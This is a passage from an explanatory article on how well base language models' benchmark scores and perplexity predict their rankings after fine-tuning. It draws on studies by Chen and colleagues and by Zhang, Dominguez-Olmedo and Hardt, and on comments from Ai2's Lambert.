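Models with higher base averages usually have higher tuned averages too, though MobileLLM-Pro is an unusual case. Chen and colleagues tested ten models in both base and tuned versions, and the order holds in 39 of the 45 possible pairs. MobileLLM-Pro is involved in three of the six exceptions. Many of the pairs are easy to rank because the models range from 270 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among the 17 pairs whose base averages are less than five points apart, the order holds in 12. A lead as small as MobileLLM-Pro's 4.5 points over Llama is therefore weak evidence that the tuned version will also score higher.

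How well a base score predicts a tuned score also depends on the benchmark. OLMo 2 1B leads Llama by 31 points on GSM8K as a base model and by less than one point after tuning. On HellaSwag, its lead is 4.2 points before tuning and 5.6 after. Tuning can evidently close a gap in arithmetic problems much more easily than a gap in predicting ordinary prose.

The largest body of evidence comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, nine of which are in Meta's table. They then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set and tested it again. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ:

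τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Without the fine-tuning, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they agreed on about 76% of pairs of models. After equal fine-tuning it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Natural Questions had been an outlier, but its average τ against the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. So a lead on one test predicts a lead on others fairly well when every model has had the same fine-tuning, and considerably less well before that.

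Zhang and colleagues also predicted the models' rankings after fine-tuning from the base models' perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv pages from 2025. All the models were older than these pages, so none could have trained on them. The perplexity rankings matched the rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78, but only 0.51 for models that were already instruction-tuned.

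The models tested differ up to 200-fold in size, and larger models tend to do better at everything, so the rankings could well agree less if every model had about one billion parameters. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so it is unclear how well the rankings carry over to tasks such as summarizing a message or calling a tool. The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning at test time, and reports that this also brings the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test closer together.

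People who build these models are not confident that the scores predict performance after tuning either. Lambert says the biggest problem is that the team at Ai2 can't tell from a base model's scores how well it will respond to tuning. Ai2 had doubts about OLMo 2 1B until it compared tuned versions, where the model did far better than expected and was the best in its class by Ai2's own evaluations. That ranking also depends on the tests. The tuned OLMo 2 leads the other three 1B models on Chen and colleagues' fourteen benchmarks, but comes last of the four on their eight harder ones, scoring 24.1 against 30.5 to 32.3 for the others.

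Lambert suggests that perplexity on carefully chosen text may be the only thing worth measuring in a base model, and Zhang and colleagues found something close to this. Huber and colleagues don't report perplexity for any of the three models in their table. Measuring it on recent text would take little computation, although Zhang and colleagues had to exclude Gemma models from their comparison because lm-eval gave unreliable perplexity values for them.
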